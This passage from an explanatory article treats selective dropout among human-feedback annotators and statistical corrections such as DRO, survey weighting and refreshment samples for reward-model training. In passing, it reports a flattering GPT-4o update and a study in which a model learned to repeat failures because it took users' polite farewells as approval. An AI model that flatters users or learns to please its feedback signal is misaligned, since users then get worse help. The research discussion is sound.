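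They also simulated a classifier, a system that sorts points into two categories. Two groups of 1,000 users began with similar accuracy, and each gained 1,000 newcomers in every round. Users left in proportion to the classifier's error rate for their group. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly less data, so the classifier shifted towards the other. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from the group with less data. In most runs, the classifier's accuracy for that group fell sharply after about 300 rounds.

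### Protecting the people the model serves worst

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Instead of minimising the average loss in the data, DRO minimises the highest average loss that could arise if the mix of users were different, within set limits. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's group, only a lower bound on how small a group it wants to protect. In practice, training minimises the average of

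max(loss − η, 0)²

where η is a threshold. Examples with a loss below η have no influence, and those far above it have a great deal. In the simulation, DRO kept both groups present and the accuracy for the smaller group at around 80%. In a further test, accuracy for a group that made up only 1% of the data was still about 75%.

They then tested DRO on people, using an autocomplete system that suggested the next word of a tweet. They trained an ordinary version and a DRO version on each mixture of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with the African-American English share ranging from 10% to 90%. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system.

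The researchers used these answers to estimate how the user base would change over time. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while slightly lowering both for users of Standard American English. The researchers assigned the workers tweets to type, regardless of the workers' own dialect. The retention figures are stated intentions rather than observed behavior, and the effects over time are simulated.

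DRO has two serious weaknesses for a feedback panel. First, it gives more weight to judgments with a high loss, which may come from an unusual taste or from a mistake. If the reward model gives an answer a 90% chance of winning, a judgment against it has a loss of 2.3, whether it comes from a thoughtful dissenter or from someone who misclicked. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users can look just like a minority. Second, DRO can give more weight only to people who are still in the data. Once everyone with a certain taste has left, there are no current judgments from them to weight more heavily.

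The goal itself is open to dispute. If the developer of the example panel knew each member's group and minimised the loss for the worst-served group, the reward model would predict an even split before and after the dropout, provided each group still had some members. This protects the result from changes in membership, but it disregards the original panel's 55% to 45% preference for the candid answer.

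### Fairness rules that make the loop worse

Treating groups equally does not necessarily keep them from leaving. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They used the same retention equation and compared four fairness rules:

- The same threshold: everyone needs the same score for approval.
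- Equal opportunity, in their version: unqualified people have the same chance of wrongful approval in both groups.
- Statistical parity: the system approves the same proportion of each group.
- Equalized loss: the system makes errors equally often in both groups.

If people leave because the system is inaccurate, the first three rules can all worsen the loop. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling, because each new system suits the larger group better. Equalizing loss keeps the shares in line with the number of newcomers, because people in both groups then have the same reason to leave.

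A rule's success depends on whether it equalises what drives people away. If applicants leave because of rejections instead of errors, equalising errors might not help. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated data and on real census records, but simulated the users' reactions in both cases. For a feedback panel, the parallel would be to equalise how satisfied the groups are, which requires more than collecting the same number of labels from each.

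Later work still finds this loop, with some qualifications. In simulations, *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) found that ordinary retraining produced the most unequal group shares and that a fairness-adjusted version reduced the imbalance. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) considers several systems competing for the same people. Each group tends to settle with the system that serves it best, and arrangements in which every system keeps a mixed audience are unstable. In such a market, someone fed up with a flattering chatbot can switch to a blunter one. The market may then serve both tastes well, although each company gets feedback from a narrower group.

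### How well the loop fits a feedback panel

The loop depends on people leaving because they dislike the model, which is plausible for users. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed activity on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models. It found that some groups of early adopters stay with a model long after newer ones appear, apparently because it suits their work.

Users who dislike a model do not always leave. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines the Keep4o movement, in which ChatGPT users campaigned to keep GPT-4o. People who protest are still giving feedback, and may give more of it than contented users. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) proposes a theoretical framework in which dissatisfied users leave and those who remain reinforce a system's habits through approving messages. It adds that people may give a disappointing system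 several chances first. By the time they leave, the developer may already have replaced the model that annoyed them.

Paid annotators are less likely to quit because they dislike the model's answers, since pay, contracts and other jobs probably matter more to most of them than the model's style. Nobody has published figures on how many quit for this reason.

Training must also favor the larger group. Language models closely match the two-number example here, because an ordinary reward model learns from pooled judgments. The loop could even be stronger in language models, because with a small β the model shifts almost completely to whichever answer has a majority, which makes it behave more like a median than a mean. But developers also use written instructions, expert tests, older data and AI judges, all of which can offset the current panel's influence.

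Finally, new recruits must fail to restore the balance. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, newcomers arrive steadily but not in large enough numbers to offset the departures. When the leaving rates are constant, each group settles at

group size = recruits per round / fraction who leave per round

Suppose a vendor recruits equally from the example panel's two groups, and 20% of group A and 5% of group B leave in every round. Equal recruitment keeps group A from disappearing, but its influence shrinks as the panel settles at one-fifth group A and four-fifths group B. The panel's average preference for the candid answer will then be 40%, and a model trained on its judgments with β at 0.1 will give that answer less than 2% of the time.

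The balance would survive only if the vendor replaced each person who left with someone of similar taste. Matching recruits on age and country may not achieve this. Recruits may also select themselves if they have heard what the model is like. Zhang and colleagues allow for this possibility by letting the number of newcomers depend on the system's decisions. But returning users could restore part of the lost feedback. *State of AI* found that some people who had stopped using DeepSeek's models later came back.

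### Has the loop appeared in language models?

None of these studies observed the whole loop, in which a model changes, people who dislike the change leave, and the next version moves further towards the preferences of those who remain. The GPT-4o episode shows at most the start of this loop, because OpenAI probably withdrew the flattering update before departures could affect later training.

The closest experiment is in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), where a small language model helped simulated users shop online for 14 simulated days and learned each night from that day's conversations. Like real users, some thanked the model, some complained, and others gave up politely or left without a word. A separate component judged from these reactions whether the model had succeeded.

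Two of five runs reached test scores of 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 for runs that learned from the true outcomes. The other three collapsed to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. On the first night, each had learned from at least one and at most three polite farewells that the system had misclassified as successes. From then on, at least 96% of what they learned came from failed attempts.

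One of these farewells came from a shopper looking for size 6.5 men's loafers for under $60. The model had bought nothing, but the shopper said that was "perfectly fine", thanked it for trying and left.

The experiment shows that a few early misreadings can send otherwise similar systems in opposite directions, much as a 1% imbalance does in Hashimoto and colleagues' calculation. It is not an example of selective dropout, because it did not test whether the mix of users changed. It also points to a problem that the retention equation leaves out, since the equation treats people who leave as only ceasing to supply data. A dissatisfied user's last message may be a polite thank-you, and a system that takes it for approval will learn to repeat what made the user leave.

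## Weighting the people who remain

A developer can correct for dropout without collecting new judgments by giving more weight to the remaining members who resemble those who left. Survey researchers have several ways of choosing the weights, which differ mainly in what the developer must know about the people who left.

### Matching known shares

Post-stratification sorts people into groups, for example by age and education, and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

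weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the panel

In the example panel, 200 members of group A and 400 of group B remain, but each group makes up half of the target population. Members of group A therefore get a weight of (1/2)/(1/3), or 1.5, and members of group B a weight of (1/2)/(2/3), or 0.75. The weighted preference for the candid answer is

(200 × 1.5 × 80% + 400 × 0.75 × 30%) / (200 × 1.5 + 400 × 0.75) = 55%

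which is the original panel's figure. The method assumes that, within each group, the people who stayed judge like the people who left. In other words, judgments must be missing at random once the developer knows the group.

Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

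Here the effective sample size is 600² / 675, or about 533, so weighting reduces the panel's precision as much as losing another 67 people would. The typical random error rises from 2.0 to 2.2 percentage points, a small increase compared with the 8.3-point bias that weighting removes.

Sometimes a developer knows how many people in the population are young and how many are graduates, but not how many are both. In that case, raking scales the panelists' weights to match the age totals, then the education totals, and repeats the two steps until both match. The weighted panel can still misrepresent a preference that only young graduates share, because raking doesn't guarantee that their combined weight matches their share of the population.

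### Weighting by the chance of staying

Inverse probability weighting uses the records of the people who left. The developer estimates each member's chance of staying, p, and gives those who stayed a weight of 1/p. In the example, 40% of group A and 80% of group B stayed, so the weights are 2.5 and 1.25. These have the same two-to-one ratio as 1.5 and 0.75, so they give the same 55%.

A statistical model can estimate p from many characteristics at once, including how someone behaved on the panel. With several waves, the developer multiplies the chances of staying through each one:

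weight = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

Each p is the probability that someone who answered all the earlier waves also answers that one, given everything recorded by then. An annotator who has gone from judging 50 pairs a week to five can therefore get a lower estimated chance of staying than their age and education alone would suggest.

Small errors in these estimates compound over waves. Someone with a 90% chance of staying through each of 12 waves has a 28% chance of staying through them all, and should get a weight of 3.5. If the model estimates 92% per wave, the weight is only 2.7, which is 23% too low. The formula also treats every departure as final. Annotators who miss a month and come back, as many members of the 2008–2009 election panel did, need a separate estimate of their chance of answering each wave.

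For a single round of answers, the basic method requires that answers be missing at random given the record and that everyone have some chance of responding (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026, *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*). Dagdoug and Haziza call the second condition an idealisation because most surveys include a few people who will practically never respond.

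The model that best predicts who responds can be a poor choice for weighting. Suppose a panel of 1,000 is split evenly between phone users, who each have a 10% chance of staying, and laptop users, who each have a 90% chance. If both groups have the same taste, the 500 people who stay represent the panel's taste without weights. Weighting them by device reduces the effective sample size from 500 to 180 without correcting any bias. A characteristic is useful for weighting only if it also predicts people's judgments. To keep weights from becoming extreme, statistical offices often group people with similar estimated chances of responding and base their weights on the group's actual response rate.

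### Borrowing strength for small groups

Sorting people by age, education, country and politics soon produces groups with only two or three members. Multilevel regression with post-stratification handles such groups in two steps. It first fits a model of the judgments themselves, such as

log-odds of choosing the candid answer = a + u(age) + u(education) + u(country)

Here a is a common baseline, and each u is an adjustment for one characteristic. The model assumes that the adjustments for, say, different countries follow a bell curve around zero, and it learns from the data how wide the curve is. It then predicts the preference P in each combination of characteristics and averages the predictions by the number of people N that the combination has in the population:

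population preference = sum of (N × P) / sum of N

The bell curve pulls estimates for small groups towards the average. In a simplified version, suppose the overall preference for the candid answer is 55% and groups typically differ from it by 10 points. If all four members of a group choose the candid answer, the model estimates the group's preference at about 61%, not 100%. With 400 members, the estimate would depend almost entirely on their answers. This makes the estimates steadier, but a small group with unusual taste will look more ordinary than it is. The method still assumes that the people who answered are typical of their group, and it also assumes that the model of their judgments is right.

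Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied the method to AI feedback. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK through Prolific, the company they work for. Each participant chatted with two anonymous models at once and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers fitted a statistical model that gave each of 28 language models an overall score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population. Because the model adds the adjustments together, they needed only the share of each age group, ethnic group and political group, not of every combination.

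Model rankings differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. In the UK, Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. A panel that lost its older members would therefore rank some models differently, and weighting by age could correct part of the error. But Petrova and colleagues used the method to compare finished models and did not train one on the results.

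### Where the weight enters training

To train a reward model on weighted judgments, the developer multiplies each judgment's loss by its weight w:

loss = −sum of w × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For a pair that many people have judged, the loss is smallest when the predicted preference equals the weighted share of votes. With weights of 1.5 and 0.75, the candid answer leads by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, as it did with the original panel. Under the earlier assumptions, with β at 0.1, the trained model would give the candid answer 88% of the time instead of 21%.

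The weights above are assigned per person, but the loss has one term per label. If members of group B give three labels each, the developer has to divide their weight by three, to 0.25 per label. Otherwise the weighted preference would be 42.5% instead of 55%, because the weights would correct for the dropout but not for the unequal workloads.

Weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced neural networks early in training but mattered less as training continued, when the network could fit all its training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the theory behind this result. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reported the same decline in networks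 that classify small images.

The same could happen to a reward model. If each pair has a single judge and the model is large enough to memorise every choice, it can push all the losses close to zero, and multiplying a loss near zero by 1.5 or 0.75 changes little. When people disagree about the same pair, no set of scores can match every choice, so the weights still matter. Stopping training early should help, and a penalty on large parameters can too, although Byrd and Lipton object that nobody knows how large a penalty would produce the intended weighting.

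Weighting improves some large reward models. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to learn the weights that would make a reward model perform best on a small, trusted set of judgments. They trained on about 155,000 comparisons by users of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. The loss on new mathematics, science and coding questions fell from 0.66 with equal weights to 0.56 with learned weights. In another experiment, weights learned with a small model also improved models up to 14 times its size, trained in a single pass over the data.

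That search made the reward model agree more with specialists and answer checkers, which is not the same as representing the public. A developer could instead use judgments from a representative sample as the trusted set, but Driss and colleagues did not test this. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting for consistency. This could undo weighting for representation if inconsistent annotators are also more tolerant, as they were in the harm ratings.

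### When the stayers are not typical of their group

Suppose group A would still prefer the candid answer 80% of the time if all 500 members had stayed, but the 200 who did stay prefer it only 70% of the time. The 300 who left must then have preferred it about 87% of the time. The weights stay the same because the group sizes have not changed, and the result is

(200 × 1.5 × 70% + 400 × 0.75 × 30%) / 600 = 50%

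The gap between the two scores is now ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, so the reward model favors neither answer. Weighting has moved the average from 43.3% to 50%, a little over half the way to 55%. A trained model would give the candid answer half the time instead of 88% of the time. The weighted data don't reveal the remaining error because both groups now have exactly the right share.

The error that remains after weighting is the sum, over all groups, of

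group's population share × (stayers' mean − whole group's mean)

In this case it is 0.5 × (70 − 80), or −5 points.

Demographic weights often fail to correct the errors caused by selective dropout, because people of the same age, sex and education can differ in the tastes that make them leave. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested many ways of weighting online surveys of volunteers against 24 reliable benchmarks. Even the best removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of characteristics mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political characteristics to the usual demographic ones reduced the average bias by a further 1.4 points.

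Pew Research Center found that increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people cut the average margin of error from 1.8 to 0.5 points but left the average bias unchanged at 6.3 points. In an earlier comparison of nine volunteer samples, the one with the lowest bias was weighted on internet use, voter registration, party and ideology as well as demographics. Pew notes that its weighting method was also more complex, so the extra characteristics may not explain all of its success.

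These surveys had to correct for people who never took part. A panel that loses members is in a better position, because it has their earlier answers. A member's early choice between a candid and a flattering answer can predict both whether they leave and their later judgments.

Suppose that in the first wave 400 of group A's 500 members chose the candid answer and 100 chose the flattering one. Those who first chose the candid answer choose it again 90% of the time, and the others choose it 40% of the time. If 30% of the first set and 80% of the second stay, the developer has:

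| First choice in group A | Original members | Stayers | Later preference for the candid answer | Weight (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 400 | 120 | 90% | 3.33 |
| Flattering | 100 | 80 | 40% | 1.25 |

These weights raise the average among group A's stayers from 70% to 80% and return the whole panel's average to 55%. The correction requires that, among people who made the same first choice, leaving does not depend on how they would judge later. People do not have to repeat their first choice every time. The correction lowers the panel's effective sample size from 533 to 480.

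Responses from the first wave cannot predict every departure. Someone who did not object to flattery until the model started praising everything they wrote may have shown no sign of that objection in earlier responses. Responses from recent waves may predict such departures better if people record their dislike before they leave.

### The case for weighting training data

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that AI developers should borrow these tools. They describe how labels become biased when the same characteristic makes people more likely both to do a task and to give a certain answer. Their example is a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, who may be keener than others to label photographs of possible violations and quicker to see a violation in them.

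A developer could recruit a more varied group of labelers, but many people do not want to label data. It could train labelers to judge more alike, but this costs money and suppresses differences that may be worth keeping. It could also leave those differences in place and weight the responses to try to give each kind of person the right influence. Weighting works only if the developer has recorded the characteristics that matter, and some crowdworkers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy.

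Eckman, Plank and Kreuter made the argument as a proposal for research and left open whether the target population should be a model's users or everyone it affects. In a keynote the following year, Eckman (2025) still listed the choice of population and how to use weights in training as open questions.

Machine-learning researchers typically do not correct for unrepresentative samples, according to course slides by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. In a survey, everyone is asked the same questions, whereas a labelling project often collects about three labels for each of thousands of items. Three people cannot represent a population, so weights can help only if the model learns patterns across many items. That is harder when different groups judge different kinds of prompts. If all the remaining members of group A judge only coding answers,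 giving them more weight reveals little about which medical advice they prefer.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, put the proposal to a first test. PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, turns weights into copies of existing labels:

1. Calculate each annotator's post-stratification weight.
2. Multiply all the weights by a constant, so that they are close to whole numbers.
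3. Round each weight and include the annotator's labels that many times.

Multiplying the weights by a constant before rounding preserves differences between them. Weights of 1.4 and 0.9 would otherwise both round to 1, leaving the data unchanged, but multiplied by ten they become 14 and 9.

The test used 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. The researchers used the share of people who had applied each label to simulate two equally common types of annotator. Strict annotators were 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than average to apply a given label, and lenient ones were less likely by the same amount. The researchers then built four data sets.

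| Data set | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The unbalanced data set has the same proportions as what remains of the example panel, so its weights are also 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2.

Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each data set. They measured calibration as the gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of people who had called it offensive. Models trained on the unbalanced data became less well calibrated as the difference between the two types of annotator grew. The calibration of the model trained on the adjusted data stayed close to that of the model trained on representative data. The F1 score, which measures how well a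 model makes yes-or-no decisions, was almost the same for all four models.

A test of yes-or-no accuracy can therefore miss a change that affects a reward model. If the predicted preference for an answer falls from 80% to 70%, the answer still wins, but its lead in the reward model's scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.85 points. A competing reward could outweigh that smaller lead more easily.

The results for hate speech were much weaker. Only 16.7% of the labels were positive, and PAIR improved neither calibration nor F1. For some differences between the annotator types, even the representative data produced worse calibration than the unbalanced data. The researchers suspect that there were too few positive labels for the adjustment to work well. PAIR looked more promising on tweets that divided the original annotators almost evenly, for both offensive language and hate speech.

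The simulation was an easy case for weighting because only the annotator's type shifted the labels, and the researchers knew everyone's type. Results on real preference data are less encouraging, as the model that Sana and colleagues trained with demographic weights barely beat the unweighted one.

Developers also need weights when they test a model. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models, one with survey weights and one without, to predict diabetes from an American health survey that deliberately includes extra older people. They measured how often each model gave a person with diabetes a higher risk than a person without it. On the raw sample, both scored 0.782. When the researchers weighted the test data to match the population, the model trained with weights scored 0.830 and the other scored 0.809, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.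 A developer who tests a reward model only on the raw judgments of the remaining panel members could similarly miss a difference that matters to the target population.

### Estimating the views of people who don't answer

Selection models try to correct for judgments that are missing not at random. They describe a person's opinion and their reluctance to answer with two linked equations:

opinion = effect of recorded characteristics + ε

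reluctance = effect of recorded characteristics + η

The terms ε and η stand for everything unrecorded, and ρ is the correlation between them. Ordinary weighting is enough if ρ is zero, because reluctant people then answer like willing people with the same recorded characteristics. Otherwise, the people who stay silent hold different opinions even when those characteristics match.

ρ is hard to estimate without the opinions of people who did not respond. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris, 2026) estimates it using signs of reluctance among people who did answer. The method is for answers on an ordered scale, such as "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied", and treats not responding as the most extreme level of reluctance. It assumes that ε and η follow a joint bell curve, and extends the pattern seen between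 willing and reluctant respondents to people who did not respond.

They tested it on about 3,000 people in the 2024 American National Election Study, using each person's rating of the interview as a sign of reluctance. They assumed, based on the survey's response rates, that 65% of those invited had not taken part. People who disliked the interview were also less satisfied with their lives. The table gives the share choosing the last answer on each scale, before and after the correction.

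| Answer | Usual survey weights | Selection model | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all satisfied with life | 2% | 15% | 0.47 |
| Religion not at all important | 20% | 30% | 0.26 |
| Economy has got worse (most negative answer) | 40% | 47% | 0.14 |
| Trust the media a great deal | 4% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Oppose the death penalty (strongest answer) | 20% | 20% | 0.03 |

For four of the eight questions Lafférs and colleagues studied, including media trust and the death penalty, ρ was too close to zero to detect. Ordinary weights may therefore be enough for some questions and badly wrong for others in the same survey. The media trust result is a reason for caution, though, because a correlation near zero should barely change the answers, yet the share reporting the highest level of trust rose from 4% to 10%. Part of that change probably comes from the model's form rather than from selection.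 The researchers present the life satisfaction result as an illustration of how sensitive such figures are, not as a new estimate of American unhappiness.

A feedback panel could treat needing reminders as a sign of reluctance. Suppose 100 of the 200 remaining members of group A answer promptly and prefer the candid answer 65% of the time, while the other 100 need reminders and prefer it 75% of the time. If the members who left continue this trend and prefer it 85% of the time, the estimate for all of group A is 79%, close to the true 80%. If they are just like the members who needed reminders, the estimate is 73%. The panel cannot tell from its data which assumption is better, and neither would work if people needed reminders only because they had small children. The result depends on a guess about people whose answers are missing, as do the corrections for users who never rate an answer.

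### What weighting costs

As a group shrinks, each remaining member must represent more people. The table shows the example panel with 400 members of group B and a shrinking group A, whose members still prefer the candid answer 80% of the time.

| Members of group A left | Weight in group A | Effective sample size | Typical random error | Preference without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 533 | 2 points | 46.7% |
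| 50 | 4.5 | 178 | 4 points | 35.6% |
| 10 | 20.5 | 39 | 8 points | 31.2% |
| 2 | 100.5 | 8 | 18 points | 30.2% |

The weighted average is correct in expectation in every row, but with two members left, one person's ratings on a bad day could decide which answer wins. Developers can cap large weights, which Oh and colleagues describe as accepting a small bias for more stable results, but the bias is not always small. With ten members of group A left, a cap of 5 raises the effective sample size from 39 to 183 but lowers the estimated preference from 55% to about 40%.

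The characteristics most useful for weighting can also be the most sensitive. Politics and personal values may predict judgments better than age does, but annotators have good reason not to reveal them to an employer. Eckman and colleagues warn that publishing annotators' characteristics, or even weights calculated from them, can threaten confidentiality. A weight of 100.5 in a public data set would show that the annotator is one of two people in a rare group.

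No population figures exist for many of these characteristics. The developer can still use the first wave as its benchmark, which corrects for dropout but leaves any mistakes in the original recruitment uncorrected. If group A had made up 30% of that panel instead of half, perfect weights for dropout would return its share only to 30%.

When every member of a group has left the panel, weighting cannot recover the group's views. Inverse probability weighting would require dividing by zero, and capping the weights does not help. Multilevel regression can still produce an estimate for the group, but only by assuming that its members would have judged like people who share some of their characteristics. The developer can reuse the group's old judgments, but these concern earlier models' answers. To learn what such people think of the current model, the developer has to collect new judgments from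 some of them.

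## Refreshing the panel with new people

New recruits can supply judgments that none of the remaining panelists can give. Topping up means replacing people who leave so that the number of judgments stays the same. A refreshment sample is a new random sample from the target population that answers the same questions at the same time as a later wave of the panel. The same recruits can serve as replacements and as a refreshment sample if the developer compares their answers with the veterans' before combining them.

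A new example shows why the comparison matters. A panel of 1,000 people chooses between a candid answer and a flattering one in two waves, and in wave 1 the vote splits evenly. Half the members then leave. The 500 who stay vote as follows:

| Choice in wave 1 | Candid in wave 2 | Flattering in wave 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Flattering | 50 | 250 | 300 |

Only 40% of the stayers choose the candid answer in wave 2. Weighting them by their wave 1 choices raises the figure to 45.8%. The developer then recruits 500 random people, and 50% of them choose the candid answer. If it simply adds them to the panel, the combined figure is 45%, which removes half of the error. If it compares the two groups first, it learns that the stayers' figure is 10 points too low and that weighting corrects only 5.8 of those points.

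Topping up the panel can also leave its bias uncorrected. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) cites research showing that substitutes in surveys tend to resemble respondents more than nonrespondents. If the 500 replacements had the same preferences as the stayers, the panel would return to full size but its results would still be off by 10 points.

### Working out how people left

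If half of the population prefers the candid answer in wave 2, about 500 of the 1,000 original members would have chosen it. 200 of the stayers did, so 300 of the 500 leavers, or 60%, would have done so. This calculation can be done without knowing why people left, but it assumes that the newcomers represent the population and that taking part has not changed the stayers' answers.

Besides the average, a developer may also want to know how many people changed their minds, or which stayers should count for more when they judge pairs that the newcomers never saw. This requires the whole table, which sorts the original members into eight cells by their choice in wave 1, the choice they made or would have made in wave 2, and whether they stayed. The developer can count the four cells of stayers. It also knows that there are 500 leavers, that 300 of them chose the candid answer in wave 1, and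 that 300 would have chosen it in wave 2. That makes seven constraints for eight cells.

Without this constraint, the number of leavers who would have chosen the candid answer both times could be anywhere from 100 to 300, so between 10% and 50% of the original panel may have changed their choice.

Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (1998), in *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples*, showed how one assumption can close this gap. Their additive dropout model describes each person's odds of staying:

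log-odds of staying = a + b × (candid in wave 1) + c × (candid in wave 2)

Each bracket is 1 if the person chose the candid answer in that wave and 0 if they did not. The model has no interaction, meaning no extra term for a particular combination of choices. Only one table then fits the example:

| Choices in waves 1 and 2 | Stayed | Left | Odds of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid, candid | 150 | 250 | 0.6 |
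| Candid, flattering | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Flattering, candid | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Flattering, flattering | 250 | 150 | 1.67 |

A candid choice in either wave multiplies the odds of staying by 0.6. In the whole panel of 1,000 members, 200 (20%) changed their choice.

If c is zero, wave 2 choices have no effect of their own on dropout, and the judgments are missing at random given the wave 1 choices. If b is zero, only the wave 2 choice affects dropout, as the economists Jerry Hausman and David Wise assumed in a 1979 model. The additive model covers both cases, and the developer can use data from the new people to test which fits better, which would be impossible with the panel's own records alone.

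However, a developer cannot use the refreshment sample to test the assumption of no interactions. That assumption would fail if changing one's mind were itself a reason to leave. For example, an annotator who used to enjoy flattery and now finds it grating might quit sooner than one who has always disliked it and is used to it. The developer can still check how the results change under different interactions. If choosing the candid answer twice made the odds of staying twice as high as the separate effects imply, 23% of the panel would have changed their choice. If it made them half as high, 17.5% would have. The wave 2 average remains 50% in every case, because it comes directly from the newcomers.

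### How well the model works

Deng and colleagues tested the additive model on 500 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 original members and 5,000 newcomers. People answered yes or no in two waves. Answering yes in wave 1 halved the odds of staying, while answering yes in wave 2 multiplied them by 3.7. Each person also either had or lacked one recorded characteristic. The table describes people who lacked it and had answered no in wave 1, with the original log-odds converted to percentages.

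| Model | Estimated share answering yes in wave 2 | How often the 95% interval contained the truth | Estimated effect of a wave 2 yes on the odds of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 57% | | × 3.7 |
| Missing at random | 63% | 0% | Assumes none |
| Hausman and Wise | 61% | 30% | × 2.1 |
| Additive | 57% | 98% | × 3.7 |

When the simulated dropout followed one of the two simpler models, that model worked well and the other did badly. The additive model worked in both cases.

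The model gave wrong answers when Deng and colleagues added an interaction. The estimated share in the table fell to about 54%, and the estimated effect of a yes in wave 2 rose to 6.6 times the odds. The model recovered the right answers once they gave it the true size of the interaction. In practice nobody knows that size, and more data of the same kind would not reveal it.

They also applied the model to a real panel, the Associated Press–Yahoo! News Election Poll. The poll had eleven waves of online interviews with Americans between November 2007 and the aftermath of the 2008 presidential election, and added three refreshment samples. They used three of the waves to examine how many people had given "a lot" of thought to the candidates.

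| | November 2007 | January 2008 | October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 29.8% | 40.3% | 65.0% |
| Refreshment sample | | 42.0% | 72.2% |

Dropout appeared to be missing at random in January but not in October, when people with a strong interest in the election were more likely to be missing, with other characteristics held equal. An estimated 78% of the absent members had given the candidates a lot of thought. Correcting for them moved the 95% interval for the whole panel from 63–67% to 65–76%. Because the two intervals overlap, this suggests bias but does not prove it. As in the income panel, relationships between variables were less affected than levels, and the estimated effects of age and earlier interest barely changed.

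The direction is surprising, because in the 2008–2009 election panel people with little interest in politics tended to leave. Deng and colleagues suggest that bonuses explain the difference. The poll paid them to members who had been slow to respond, and these members were more often uninterested in politics. A feedback vendor that offers bonuses to reluctant annotators could likewise reverse its dropout bias.

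The result has a less flattering explanation. People with little interest in politics may have been more willing to join a political survey a year before the election than a month before it. The October newcomers would then have been unusually interested, and the model would have overestimated the absent members' interest by treating them as similar to the newcomers.

More waves create more unknowns. With three waves and two refreshment samples, the table has 32 cells, and the data provide 16 constraints. Inviting people who missed wave 2 back for wave 3 raises the number of constraints to 20, and questioning the first group of newcomers again in wave 3 raises it to 22. A developer therefore learns more by inviting dropouts back and keeping its newcomers than by questioning each new sample once. *Nonignorable Attrition in Multi-Period Panels With Refreshment Samples* (Hoonhout and Ridder,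 2019) extends the additive model to any number of waves, one departure at a time.

### Raking the stayers to both waves

Raking is a simpler way to fill in the table. The developer starts with the stayers' shares and alternately adjusts them to match the original panel's 50–50 split in wave 1 and the newcomers' 50–50 split in wave 2.

| Choices in waves 1 and 2 | Stayers | After matching wave 1 | After matching wave 2 | After matching wave 1 again | Final |
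|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid, candid | 30% | 37.5% | 40.9% | 39.0% | 39.7% |
| Candid, flattering | 10% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Flattering, candid | 10% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Flattering, flattering | 50% | 41.7% | 38.5% | 40.4% | 39.7% |

The first rescaling is ordinary weighting by wave 1 choice, and it gives the same 45.8% for the candid answer in wave 2. The later steps add information from the newcomers.

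Raking changes the totals but preserves how strongly the wave 1 and wave 2 choices are related. Among the stayers, the odds of choosing the candid answer in wave 2 are 15 times as high for those who chose it in wave 1 as for those who did not, since (150 × 250) / (50 × 50) = 15. This odds ratio is also 15 in the final table.

The result differs slightly from the additive model's 40% and 10% because the two methods rule out interactions on different scales. Raking assumes that each choice multiplies the *chance* of staying, whereas the additive model assumes that it multiplies the *odds*. In the raked table, 63% of those who preferred flattery both times stayed, compared with 49% of those who switched and 38% of those who preferred candor both times, so each candid choice multiplies the chance by about 0.77.

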